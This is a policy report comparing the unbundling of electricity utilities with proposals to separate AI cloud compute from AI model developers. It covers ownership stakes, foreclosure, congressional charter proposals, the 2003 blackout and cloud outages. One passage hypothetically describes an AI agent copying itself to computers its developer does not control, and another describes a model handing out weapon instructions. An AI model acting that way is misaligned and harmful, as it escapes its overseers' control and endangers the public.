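# Where the comparison between electricity unbundling and the separation of AI compute from AI models breaks down

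## How electricity was separated and how AI is organised today

Structural separation is a rule that one company may not own businesses at two specified stages of a supply chain. American lawmakers have used such rules to keep railroads out of coal mining and banks out of commerce. From the 1990s, many governments applied the idea to electricity by splitting up companies that had generated power, carried it and billed for it, which the industry calls unbundling. A few policy writers now want a similar split in artificial intelligence, between companies that own data centers and companies that build models. Regulators have some thirty years of experience with divided electricity companies, so that industry is an obvious place to look for how such a split would affect safety. But the two industries had different structures to begin with, and AI is already partly separated.

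### Electricity before and after the 1990s

Electricity reaches a customer in four stages. Power plants produce it (generation), high-voltage lines carry it over long distances (transmission), and low-voltage lines take it through a town to homes and businesses (distribution). In the last stage, retail, a company buys power on customers' behalf and bills them. *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur, 2023) points out that retail needs no hardware, so a retailer can be an office with a trading desk.

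For most of the twentieth century, a single American utility usually did all four jobs within its territory. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, traces this arrangement partly to the 1932 collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire, which lost investors more than $2 billion. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the remaining utility combinations, and by the 1940s policymakers treated generation and distribution as natural monopolies, meaning businesses in which one supplier can serve an area more cheaply than two. The regional utility got an exclusive franchise. In exchange, a state commission controlled its prices through cost-of-service regulation, which meant reviewing what the utility had spent and letting it charge enough to recover the approved costs plus a reasonable return.

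When one company owned both the power plants and the lines, the same managers could plan them together, and the regulatory commission knew which company was responsible for an outage. But the company had little reason to spend less, because it could pass approved spending on to captive customers. England and Wales broke up their state generating board in 1990, creating competing generators and a separate grid company. Several US states began restructuring in the late 1990s.

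American states made their biggest changes to power generation. Many made the old utilities sell their power plants or run them in a separate entity that sold power at market prices, and let independent producers build plants. Where a utility had once needed to persuade its regulator before building a plant, an investor who expected a plant to be profitable could now build one and bear the loss if it wasn't.

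Once different companies owned the power plants, the job of coordinating them went to independent grid operators, which Americans call regional transmission organizations (RTOs) or independent system operators. An RTO runs the auctions in which generators sell power wholesale. It tells plants to raise or lower their output minute by minute so that supply matches demand, and it pays some of them to keep capacity ready at short notice. It also has to give every generator access to the transmission lines on equal terms, so that a utility with its own plants cannot crowd out its rivals.

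Transmission and distribution remained monopolies because nobody wanted two sets of power lines down the same street. Regulators still review investment in the lines and set the charges that pay for it. A smaller group of states also opened retail to competition. Customers there can choose their retailer, but the local utility's wires still deliver the power.

Borenstein and colleagues calculate that by 2021 about 69% of the electricity delivered in the United States went to regions with a regional transmission organization (RTO), and about 44% went to markets with significant retail competition. The 69% figure overstates how far separation went, because in much of the Midwest traditionally regulated utilities belong to an RTO but still own their power plants.

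### Accounting, legal and ownership unbundling

Electricity industries can be unbundled to different degrees, though people who say that a country unbundled its industry often leave out how far it went. Under accounting unbundling, a single company keeps separate books for its network and its other businesses, which lets a regulator check whether the network is subsidising the company's own plants. Nothing else has to change. Legal unbundling puts the network into a separate company, usually with its own management, but a common parent still owns it and collects the profits. Ownership unbundling removes the common parent by barring whoever controls the network from also controlling a generator or a retailer.

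The European Union went through these degrees in order. It required separate accounts in 1996 and legally separate network companies in 2003. In 2009 it made ownership unbundling the standard model for transmission, while allowing member states some weaker arrangements under closer supervision. The American states mixed the degrees. Some utilities sold their plants to unaffiliated companies, which was ownership unbundling, while others moved them into an affiliate, which was only legal unbundling. The RTOs added another variant, in which utilities kept their transmission lines but gave up operating them.

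The degree of separation matters a good deal for an argument about safety. Suppose a parent company owns a network and a power plant through separate subsidiaries. If careless upkeep of the network costs the plant a week of sales, the parent bears the loss, so it has a reason to pay for better upkeep. After ownership unbundling, the plant has a different owner, and the network company bears the loss only if a contract, a fine or a lawsuit shifts it back.

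### Who owns the layers of AI

Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into chips, clouds, models and applications. The chips are specialised processors that do the calculations for training and running a model. Cloud companies fill data centers with them and rent out the capacity, often on multi-year contracts. A model developer uses that capacity to train a model, tests it, and decides whether to release it. Applications are the products built on top, such as a coding assistant or a search engine that writes answers.

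In this report, the compute layer means the chips, data centers and cloud services on which developers train and run models. A compute provider is a company that owns or rents out any of these. The model layer means the work of training, testing and releasing models.

Google resembles the old integrated utility. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest clouds, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own search engine, maps and phones. Amazon and Microsoft have bigger clouds and also train models, but the best-known models on their machines come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both developers rent most of their compute, largely from companies that own shares in them.

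OpenAI's oldest tie is to Microsoft. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies loosened the exclusivity terms of their agreement in April 2026, and Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, a stake of roughly 5% according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI's biggest supplier, however, may be Oracle. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts their contract at about $300 billion. This figure is rough, because the tracker counts contracts at face value, caps included, and OpenAI has made no public filing to check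 it against. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is firmer, because it comes from Microsoft's quarterly filing. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found there that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

Anthropic's terms are easier to see because it went public in November 2026 and had to disclose them. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, based on figures in Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Amazon also holds notes that could raise its share to just under 24%. These stakes give the two companies almost no say, because the shares generally have no votes and an entity called Founder LLC was to hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

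The purchase contracts are more binding. Anthropic has committed to pay three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026) calculated this total in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* from the amended prospectus of November 2. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, but it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

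| Compute provider | Share of cloud revenue | Own models | Investments in developers | Anthropic's minimum purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | Nova | 14.7% of Anthropic, roughly 5% of OpenAI | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | 20% | MAI | $13 billion promised to OpenAI; also an investor in Anthropic | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Google | 13% | Gemini | 13.7% of Anthropic | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

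Some suppliers also lend to developers. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent on its chips, with 9% interest that accumulates on the debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. So a compute provider can profit from a developer's growth through rent, shares and loans at the same time, while selling a rival model.

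Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn enough about its business to compete better against it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the passages. An independent power producer could have raised much the same concerns about a utility that owned both the lines and a competing plant, which is why regional transmission organizations (RTOs) have a duty to provide equal access.

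Anthropic's response is a program called Anthropic Direct, under which it will rent data centers from more landlords and pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Journalists describe this as Anthropic building its own data centers, but partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of leases signed but not yet begun. Other developers do own their machines. Meta trains its models in its own data centers, and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, has so much capacity that it agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of it through 2029.

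Kshirsagar describes the industry as a set of coalitions, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, in which the developer is the subordinate partner. This description fitted 2025 better than it fits late 2026, because OpenAI now takes money from Amazon and uses Oracle's machines, while Anthropic rents from all three big cloud providers and from SpaceX. "Subordinate" also seems too strong for a company whose largest suppliers have no voting rights in it, but a developer that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, however much computing it uses, is hardly independent of them.

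In electricity terms, Google is an integrated utility, and Anthropic is a separate company in which its suppliers have invested. The European rule for transmission companies mainly restricts control, voting rights and board seats, and it allows a small, purely financial holding. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic would probably pass such a test, but Gemini and Nova would not, because the compute provider owns the developer outright. A separation rule copied from electricity would therefore have its greatest effect inside the cloud companies, and it might leave the rental contracts and loans unchanged.

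### Outages and AI safety failures

Engineers call an electricity supply reliable if it is available when customers want it. Borenstein and colleagues note that this usage is unusual, because for most products reliability refers to quality or durability, and buyers take availability for granted. Cloud companies use the word roughly as utilities do. In October 2025, reliability failures caused by human errors at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds knocked out WhatsApp, Reddit, the Alaska Airlines website and some people's access to their bank accounts, and the remedy was to restore service.

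An AI safety failure is serious harm, or loss of human control, that comes from what a model does or helps someone do. A model might give a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon, or an AI agent might copy itself to computers that its developer does not control. In both cases the servers are working, and the harm depends on their working. A sensible operator would first switch the model off, which customers would experience as an outage. A developer's safety record could therefore be good or terrible whatever its uptime.

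Electricity companies face a smaller version of this conflict. When wildfire risk is high, Californian utilities sometimes cut power to certain lines to keep them from sparking a fire. Customers on those lines lose power, and the national outage figures count those hours the same way as hours lost after a storm.

Power outages and AI safety failures can be connected. A hospital that relies on a model may be harmed when the model is unavailable, and someone could misuse a model to help attack a power grid. But neither case makes an AI safety failure a kind of outage, so evidence about how reliable the electricity supply was after unbundling cannot simply replace evidence about AI.

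The two industries share a need for resilience investment, which is spending now that prevents or limits rare, severe failures later. Examples include a flood wall around a substation, a month of testing for dangerous abilities before a developer releases a model, and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. This spending is easy to put off because the disaster may not happen before the manager who saved the money leaves, and because much of the damage may fall on other people. An owner of both stages at least suffers the damage at both. In either industry, a rule that separates the owners changes who pays for a precaution and who benefits from it. The question is whether it also changes how much anyone spends on preventing failure.

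## Three readings of the electricity record

People can draw three different conclusions about AI from the electricity record. The first is that splitting the utilities was a mistake that nobody should repeat with AI. The second is that the split worked, provided governments also wrote rules for the separated companies. The third is that the history of power cuts has very little to do with AI safety, whichever way it turned out.

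Two works that favour separating AI compute from AI models compare computing to electricity. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want the law to treat cloud companies as utilities that sell computing capacity for all kinds of uses, as power companies sell electricity. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, quotes a congressional research report that likens cloud computing to the supply of electricity and water. Both comparisons are about the product, a standard service that nearly everyone needs, rather than the results of breaking up the utilities. The economists who studied the break-up were writing about power companies, not AI. This section therefore reconstructs from their findings both the case against separating AI and the case for setting the electricity record aside.

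### The case against splitting integrated firms

A wind farm in a remote valley and the high-voltage line needed to connect it are each worthless without the other. A utility that owns both can add up the costs and build both or neither. If two companies are involved, the one that builds first has no other partner, so the second can demand better terms. A long contract helps, but nobody can write one that covers every change in prices, demand and technology over thirty years. Economists call the cost of such bargaining a transaction cost, and they expect it to be highest when an investment is useful with only one partner.

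Economists have also tried to measure vertical economies, the savings a utility makes by running several stages itself. *The Effects of Vertical Separation and Competition* (Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs, 2024) lists studies by Kaserman and Mayo (1991), Kwoka (2002) and others that found evidence of such savings at American utilities, along with similar findings for power companies in Japan and Europe. Some evidence from 16 European countries between 1998 and 2008 also links vertical separation to lower investment in power plants and networks.

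Separating ownership may also reduce safety. Separate owners no longer bear each other's losses, and each can assume that the other has dealt with a danger they share. A precaution that protects both may then go unfunded.

This argument, applied to AI, favours companies like Google. Google can decide in a single plan how to design its chips, how heavily to guard the data centers that store Gemini's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and when to release the next version. If a law made Google sell its cloud, Gemini's developer would have to negotiate for that security with a cloud provider that has many other customers and loses little if someone steals the model.

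The argument is serious, but the evidence for vertical economies is weaker than it used to be. Before restructuring, most of America's private utilities were integrated, so economists had few separated companies to compare them with. Pollitt and colleagues regard it as an open question whether vertical economies exist at all. About half of the states had passed restructuring laws by 2000, so they could compare how efficiency changed at utilities that sold their power plants with how it changed at utilities in states that never restructured. They took a fall of at least half in the book value of a utility's plants within a year as the sign of a sale, and identified 29 such utilities. They measured inefficiency by how much more input a company used than the best comparable company. Across their models, divestiture and competition together made utilities more efficient, although the size of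 the gain depended on how they modelled production and how many years they followed the companies.

This result combines the effects of separation and the competition it made possible, so separation itself may have caused a loss that the gains from competition outweighed. The study also leaves out the expenses of the independent grid operators that took over coordination, though these seem small. Pollitt and colleagues cite an estimate of about $150 million a year for a full grid operator handling 280,000 gigawatt-hours, or roughly a twentieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

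Integrated owners also have their own reason to underinvest. If a utility owns the only power plants near a city, a new transmission line lets in cheaper power from elsewhere and reduces the utility's sales, so it may prefer not to build the line. Cost studies are also hard to use in an argument about safety, because a company can have low costs by coordinating well or by skimping on protection, and its accounts may look much the same either way.

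### The foreclosure problem

Advocates of separation start from a different failing of integrated firms. A company that controls something its rivals need can use that control to weaken them, which economists call foreclosure. Google rents computers to Anthropic and also sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Google earns money from renting out chip time, but some of that time helps Anthropic win customers from Gemini. Google could respond by raising the price, delivering its newest chips late, or studying what Anthropic does on its machines and copying it. Anthropic warned its investors about this risk, which exists whether or not Google has done any of these things.

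An old objection to this story, known as the one-monopoly-profit theory, is that a supplier with power over a rival doesn't need to ruin it, because the supplier can collect its profit by charging the rival a high price. Narechania and Sitaraman mention this objection and think that even people who accept it might make an exception for AI. The theory works best when the supplier can charge whatever it likes. If a contract or a regulator holds the price down, the supplier may make more money by taking the rival's customers.

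Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model. His subject is one layer higher up: a developer that sells other companies access to its model while running an application of its own. But a cloud company with its own model faces the same choice. In Besanson's model, the supplier decides what quality of service each customer gets, such as how fast the system answers and which features it includes. At the supplier's most profitable choice, its own application gets better service than its rivals' applications when

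$$\alpha \, m \, s_U \, [(1 - s_U) + s] \; > \; \frac{p \, \rho \, \eta}{q}$$

The left side is what the supplier gains in the market for applications. It grows with $\alpha$, the share of an application's quality that depends on the supplier's service, and with $m$, the supplier's profit margin on its own application. The supplier's market share is $s_U$, and each rival's is $s$. The right side is the revenue that the supplier risks by serving its rivals badly. Here $p$ is the price of access, $\rho$ is the probability that a rival uses the service, $\eta$ is how strongly a rival reacts to a change in quality, and $q$ is the quality the rival currently gets.

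Structural separation removes the left side. A supplier with no application of its own has no margin to protect, so degrading its service only loses it revenue. The right side shows when a developer can protect itself without such a law. Anthropic rents from all three big cloud providers and from SpaceX, so in principle it could take its business elsewhere and $\eta$ should be high. But it owes three of those suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines, so they have less revenue to lose by degrading its service until their contracts end.

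Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it a reason to treat Anthropic better than Anthropic's competitors, because Amazon profits when Anthropic does well. Ramzanali reports that an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of America's two competition regulators, found this kind of favouritism. The big cloud companies gave better prices to their partners, especially to model developers they had invested in. One of them moved a startup down the queue for scarce chips in order to serve a large developer that was its partner. A law that only stopped cloud companies from owning developers would have allowed this, because the large developer was a customer of the cloud company and not part of it.

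### Proposals for separating AI

This is why the advocates rarely propose a split alone. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it, mainly because such a rule is easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check who owns what. Enforcing equal treatment inside an integrated company would mean comparing prices and service across thousands of transactions and relying on complaints from customers who are afraid of annoying their supplier. But a separated cloud company could still turn customers away or charge more than they could pay. So they would also require it to serve every customer on equal and public terms, and they mention that regulators in other industries have sometimes set prices directly.

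Electricity reformers similarly both split off the power plants and gave independent operators a duty to provide equal access to the lines. The best argument for the optimistic reading is that governments can make somebody responsible for the access and coordination problems that separation creates. If a split goes badly, a lack of rules may be to blame rather than the split itself.

Narechania and Sitaraman also concede that integration can have technical benefits. A company can more easily design a chip for a particular job if it also runs the software. They compare the question with the dispute over whether cable companies had to let rival internet providers use their wires. The cable companies' defenders argued that good service required control of the network. Such a claim is hard to judge because a company would make it whether or not it was true, so Narechania and Sitaraman would leave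 the decision to an expert regulator with the power to collect technical information.

Ramzanali goes into more detail about where to split the companies. He puts rented hardware and the basic tools for building on it, which he thinks nobody can practically separate today, on one side, and AI models, AI applications and finished software products on the other. The separated companies could not share staff or board members. He would also add rules on equal treatment, make it easier for customers to move their data, designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, restrict ownership by foreign adversaries, and require cloud companies to know who their customers are.

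Two details of this blueprint matter for the comparison with electricity. It would ban committed-spend discounts, in which a customer gets a lower price for promising to buy a minimum amount. Anthropic's cloud contracts set minimum purchases, so the ban might affect ties between Anthropic and its cloud providers that an ownership rule would not. The blueprint also exempts companies that use their data centers only for themselves, so Meta could keep both its data centers and its models. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect cloud customers, because Meta would have none. It would be odd in a safety rule, because running a dangerous model on its developer's own computers doesn't make it less dangerous.

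*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, presents a set of options rather than a single plan, including four possible separations within AI: keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models), making technology giants sell their clouds, keeping model developers out of other AI markets, and stopping chip designers from investing in developers. These would have quite different effects. For example, the first would let Amazon keep its cloud if it gave up its Nova models, while the second would separate the cloud from Amazon's retail business without settling who could build models.

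The broadest proposal comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle. Her framework, published on October 1, 2026, would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. She borrows from outside the electricity industry, taking structural separation and constant supervision from the charters of national banks, and testing before release from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons (*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026).

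Under the framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, and all of them would have to seek reapproval every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before allowing their release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. The framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes, presumably including Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, which the European rule for electricity networks would probably have allowed. The effect on those shares is uncertain because the framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

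Jayapal has been clear that Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said so in answer to a question on December 1, 2026, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. The title refers to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks.

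She also makes the most direct claim that separation would improve safety. In her article *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she argues that market structure, surveillance and the profit motive drive AI's various risks, and that breaking the technology giants' hold would let more responsible models emerge. Narechania and Sitaraman are more careful. They think a company with no serious competitors has little reason to fix a biased or inaccurate product, so competition might help, but they do not claim it is sure to. They also suggest that lawmakers could make cloud companies liable for what their customers do, which would push the companies to screen customers.

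The optimistic reading has a gap, because government tests and emergency shutdowns could work as well on an integrated company as on a separated one. If Congress passed all of Jayapal's framework and AI became safer, it would be hard to tell whether the split had contributed. Separation might also do less for resilience than its advocates hope. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a failure at one of the few big clouds could shut down dozens of AI applications at once, but separating the cloud and model businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would leave the same three big clouds.

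Equal-access rules could make it harder for developers to limit access to a dangerous model. Besanson counts restricted access to the best models as a kind of foreclosure, citing Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Claude Opus 4.7 while limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview. A developer might hold a model back because it is dangerous, because exclusive access is profitable, or for both reasons. A strict rule against unequal access would treat all three cases alike. Ramzanali's version leaves some room for judgement because it protects only customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use" of a cloud.

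### What happened to reliability

Research on reliability supports the pessimists on spare capacity but is less clear about actual interruptions. Across 15 OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) between 1987 and 2013, more separation was associated with less spare generating capacity. The usual measure is the reserve factor, which is the capacity available at the yearly peak divided by demand at that moment. It averaged 1.19, meaning 19% more capacity than demand. On a scale from 0 for an integrated industry to 6 for a fully separated one, each extra point was associated with a reserve factor 0.063 lower. The highest score in the sample was 3.56, which corresponds to a reserve factor about 0.22 lower than at a score of 0. But separation had no statistically significant relationship with unplanned disturbances on the wires, for which figures covered only eight to eleven European countries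 from 2002. A separate comparison of 14 European countries from 2001 to 2010 did find worse network reliability after unbundling. The American study by Pollitt and colleagues has a control group, but it measures efficiency, so it cannot settle a question about outages.

The dispute arises mainly because governments often split companies, let in competitors and sold state-owned firms within a few years of each other, so country-level figures cannot cleanly separate the effects. In the same 15 countries, opening the market to new entrants was also associated with a lower reserve factor, while privatisation was associated with a slightly higher one. Whether losing capacity was harmful is also open to argument, because regulated utilities could charge customers for plants they hardly needed, and some of the lost capacity may have been waste. American figures are harder still to interpret because,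 as Pollitt and colleagues note, several states let utilities move fixed costs from generation to the wires to make competition appear more successful.

### The case for setting the record aside

A sceptic could accept all those figures and still doubt that they are very relevant to AI safety. The closest counterpart to a power system's reserve is spare computing capacity. More of it helps a cloud company keep its customers' models running when a data center fails, but does not affect whether those models will help someone make a weapon.

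Narechania and Sitaraman give two examples that illustrate the point, although they do not use them for this purpose. In one, a storm knocks out a cloud company's data center and the applications that depend on it. In the other, a widely used medical model gives doctors plausible but wrong diagnoses. Only the first resembles a blackout, because the medical model does its harm while every computer is working.

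Separation could also make outages rarer but the release of dangerous models more common. Customers notice an outage immediately, so competing developers have good reason to prevent outages. But customers cannot easily see how long a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, so a developer in a hurry could shorten those tests without losing sales. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal says that a handful of technology giants are already in a dangerous race to the bottom. If she is right, a split that helps more developers enter the market might bring more companies into that race, and slowing it would depend mostly on the government tests in her framework.

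This seems right about outage statistics, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore electricity altogether. The industry's history also contains evidence about how managers behave when they alone pay for a precaution and others share the benefit. Power companies have had to prepare for reactor accidents and extreme cold as well as ordinary equipment failures, and economists have studied what happened to nuclear plants after utilities sold them. This evidence could be useful for AI even if outage statistics are not.

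### Where the readings disagree

The three readings depend on different beliefs about the two industries, and most of these are questions of fact:

- How tightly are the stages bound together? In a power grid, a fault in one company's equipment can disturb other companies' equipment within seconds. The case against separation is stronger if compute and models need similarly close coordination, and weaker if a developer can move its work to another cloud.
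- Can a developer buy protection from a compute provider? If contracts can specify security and pay for it, separate ownership need not leave a shared danger to nobody.
- Can outsiders tell when safety is getting worse? Regulators can count power cuts. The rules that are supposed to make separation work need something comparable to enforce.
- Which company creates the danger, and which one can reduce it? If the developer does nearly all of both, it matters less who owns the computers.
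- Did separated power companies neglect rare disasters, or only trim spare capacity that customers were paying too much for?
- Who took over coordination after the utilities split, what powers did they need, and does anyone in AI have those powers?

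## Physical coupling in the grid and the links between compute and models

A power system stays physically connected even when different companies own its parts. Across the eastern two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada, generators, lines and customers work as a single machine. The links that let a fault spread between companies within seconds are called physical coupling. If AI data centers and AI models were coupled as tightly, putting them under separate owners could be dangerous, because one company would suffer from another's mistake before the two could discuss it.

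### How one fault becomes a blackout

Power companies can store only a little electricity, so plants have to produce nearly all of it as customers use it. In North America the current alternates at a frequency of 60 hertz, or sixty cycles a second, and every generator on the same grid has to match it. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When customers use less, it rises. Small drifts are normal, but large ones make the machines vibrate, which can damage turbine blades. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains this physics. Operators also have to control voltage, roughly the pressure that drives the current. If it falls too low it can collapse, and if it rises too high, electricity can jump across the insulation.

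Grid operators generally cannot choose which line power takes, because devices that control alternating current the way valves control water have been too expensive for general use. Power divides among all available paths, with more flowing through those with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). Suppose three identical lines each bring 600 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 1,000. If one fails, the other two immediately carry 900 each. If a second fails, the last line would have to carry 1,800. It would overheat and sag, and could short-circuit by touching a tree.

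Operators guard against this by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major line or plant, which engineers call the N-1 criterion. After a loss, the 2003 rules gave them thirty minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive another. In the example, the city keeps its power after the first failure, but to prepare for a second, the operator would have to start up plants inside the city or cut off some customers.

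Protective equipment can then make the problem worse. Generators have devices that disconnect them when frequency or voltage drifts too far. Each disconnection protects a generator but, as Borenstein and colleagues explain, it can increase the drift and cause more generators to disconnect. When the grid is short of power, the way to stop this is to disconnect customers, which the industry calls load shedding. Load shedding must be fast and large enough for the remaining plants to supply everyone still connected.

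### The 2003 blackout

Early in the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a midsized power plant in Ohio shut down unexpectedly. Its owner, the utility FirstEnergy, also owned transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron. At 2:14 p.m. the computers in FirstEnergy's control room began to fail, and its operators lost track of the state of their grid. Between 3:05 and 3:57 three of the company's main lines failed because it had let trees grow too close to them. Smaller lines, which now had to carry more power, began to fail at 3:39.

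Borenstein and colleagues write that by late afternoon, only cutting off power to much of the Cleveland area could have stabilized the grid. Nobody did so, and FirstEnergy had no adequate system for doing it automatically. Another main line failed at 4:05:57, and the failures soon spread too fast for anyone to manage by telephone. Lines and power plants in Michigan disconnected between 4:10:36 and 4:10:37. By 4:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and within another minute or so it had broken into islands that each had to balance supply and demand alone.

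About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. Some Americans waited four days to get it back, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Most of Québec escaped because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current lines, which pass on disturbances less readily. However, these lines cannot instantly supply extra power when a neighbour loses a plant. Engineers can therefore loosen physical coupling, but they give up some mutual support.

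The task force blamed four groups of failures. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the grid around Cleveland was. FirstEnergy did not notice conditions worsening, and it had not trimmed its trees. The organizations responsible for overseeing the wider grid did not give it effective help in time. The Midwest's grid operator was using some out-of-date data, and it lacked full authority over FirstEnergy because the utility had not signed its agreement with transmission owners. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the industry's voluntary reliability rules mandatory.

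Unbundling is not among the four causes, but the task force did not rule it out, and recommended an independent study of how restructuring and competition affect reliability. The blackout is poor evidence that common ownership prevents such failures, since FirstEnergy owned both the plant that shut down and the lines that hit the trees. Trimming trees costs little compared with several billion dollars of damage, but most of the people who lost power lived far from FirstEnergy's lines, and the company had little financial reason to consider them.

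### Why the grid needs a common operator

In most industries, a supplier that fails to deliver lets down its own customers and can compensate them. On a grid, it is hard to tell at the time which supplier has failed. Borenstein and colleagues point out that operators do not measure every plant's output and every customer's use in real time. They infer the overall balance from frequency and voltage. When there is too little power, operators usually cut off neighbourhoods at random, regardless of which retailers serve them. A retailer that bought too little power can therefore cause another retailer's customers to lose theirs.

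Investigators can work out who was responsible later, but the task force took more than seven months to finish its report on a collapse whose last stage took minutes. Contracts and lawsuits are also too slow, so someone must be able to order a plant to change its output, or a utility to cut off customers, without first proving who caused the problem. Most economists who study electricity markets agree that market forces alone would not provide this service efficiently. They agree less about how far to rely on markets for investment in new plants, because regulators can trace a failure to plan or invest to a particular company.

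An electricity grid needs a common operator whether or not it is unbundled. In 2003 nearly 3,500 utility organizations shared the North American grid, and an integrated utility could black out its neighbours just as a separated one could. Owning power plants does not protect a utility from a drop in frequency that starts two states away. Physical coupling is therefore mainly an argument for an operator with good information and real authority, whoever owns the plants. It is an argument against separation only to the extent that separation gives that operator more companies to coordinate.

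### What happens when a cloud fails

Around noon on November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email, Teams messaging service and Copilot AI assistant began to fail. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour. The outage affected police departments, schools and governments, and lasted more than 24 hours according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

Microsoft traced the global Outlook outage to a hidden bug in an update it had begun installing in July. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without causing problems. Then traffic rose while some servers were unavailable, and the bug made overloaded machines stop responding. Spiker (2026) reported in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that, at the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway had stopped.

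The outage looks much like a grid failure, because in a cascade of servers, as in a cascade of power lines, the load from those that fail shifts to those still running. But Microsoft's engineers could redirect or refuse some of the traffic, an option that a power grid lacks. *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that rerouting and blocking had brought only partial improvement. Even so, a server that refuses a request does not send a surge into a rival's data center. The outage did affect OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but through the connectors that link them to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which can fail while the rest of a chatbot keeps working.

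Other cloud failures take a whole AI service offline. Amazon's October 2025 outage in its Northern Virginia data centers lasted about fourteen and a half hours, based on the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

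An outage like this is expensive, but it does not make the model more dangerous. The exception is a partial outage. If a developer runs its misuse filter, a second program that checks requests for signs of danger, on separate servers, and those servers fail while the main model keeps running, dangerous requests could get through. The developer can prevent this, whether it owns or rents the servers, by making the model refuse all requests when the filter is unavailable, though this causes more outages.

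A developer can also move its work to another provider, but this is difficult. Running a finished model elsewhere means copying its weights, adapting the software to a different company's chips and finding enough unused chips. Finding chips may be the hardest step during a big outage, when other customers want the same spare capacity. Anthropic is better placed than most because it already runs Claude on several clouds, but its other suppliers would not normally keep enough machines idle to replace a supplier that failed. A training run is harder to move, since it may depend on tens of thousands of chips connected in a particular way. But the developer can save its progress and resume later, so an interruption usually just delays the run.

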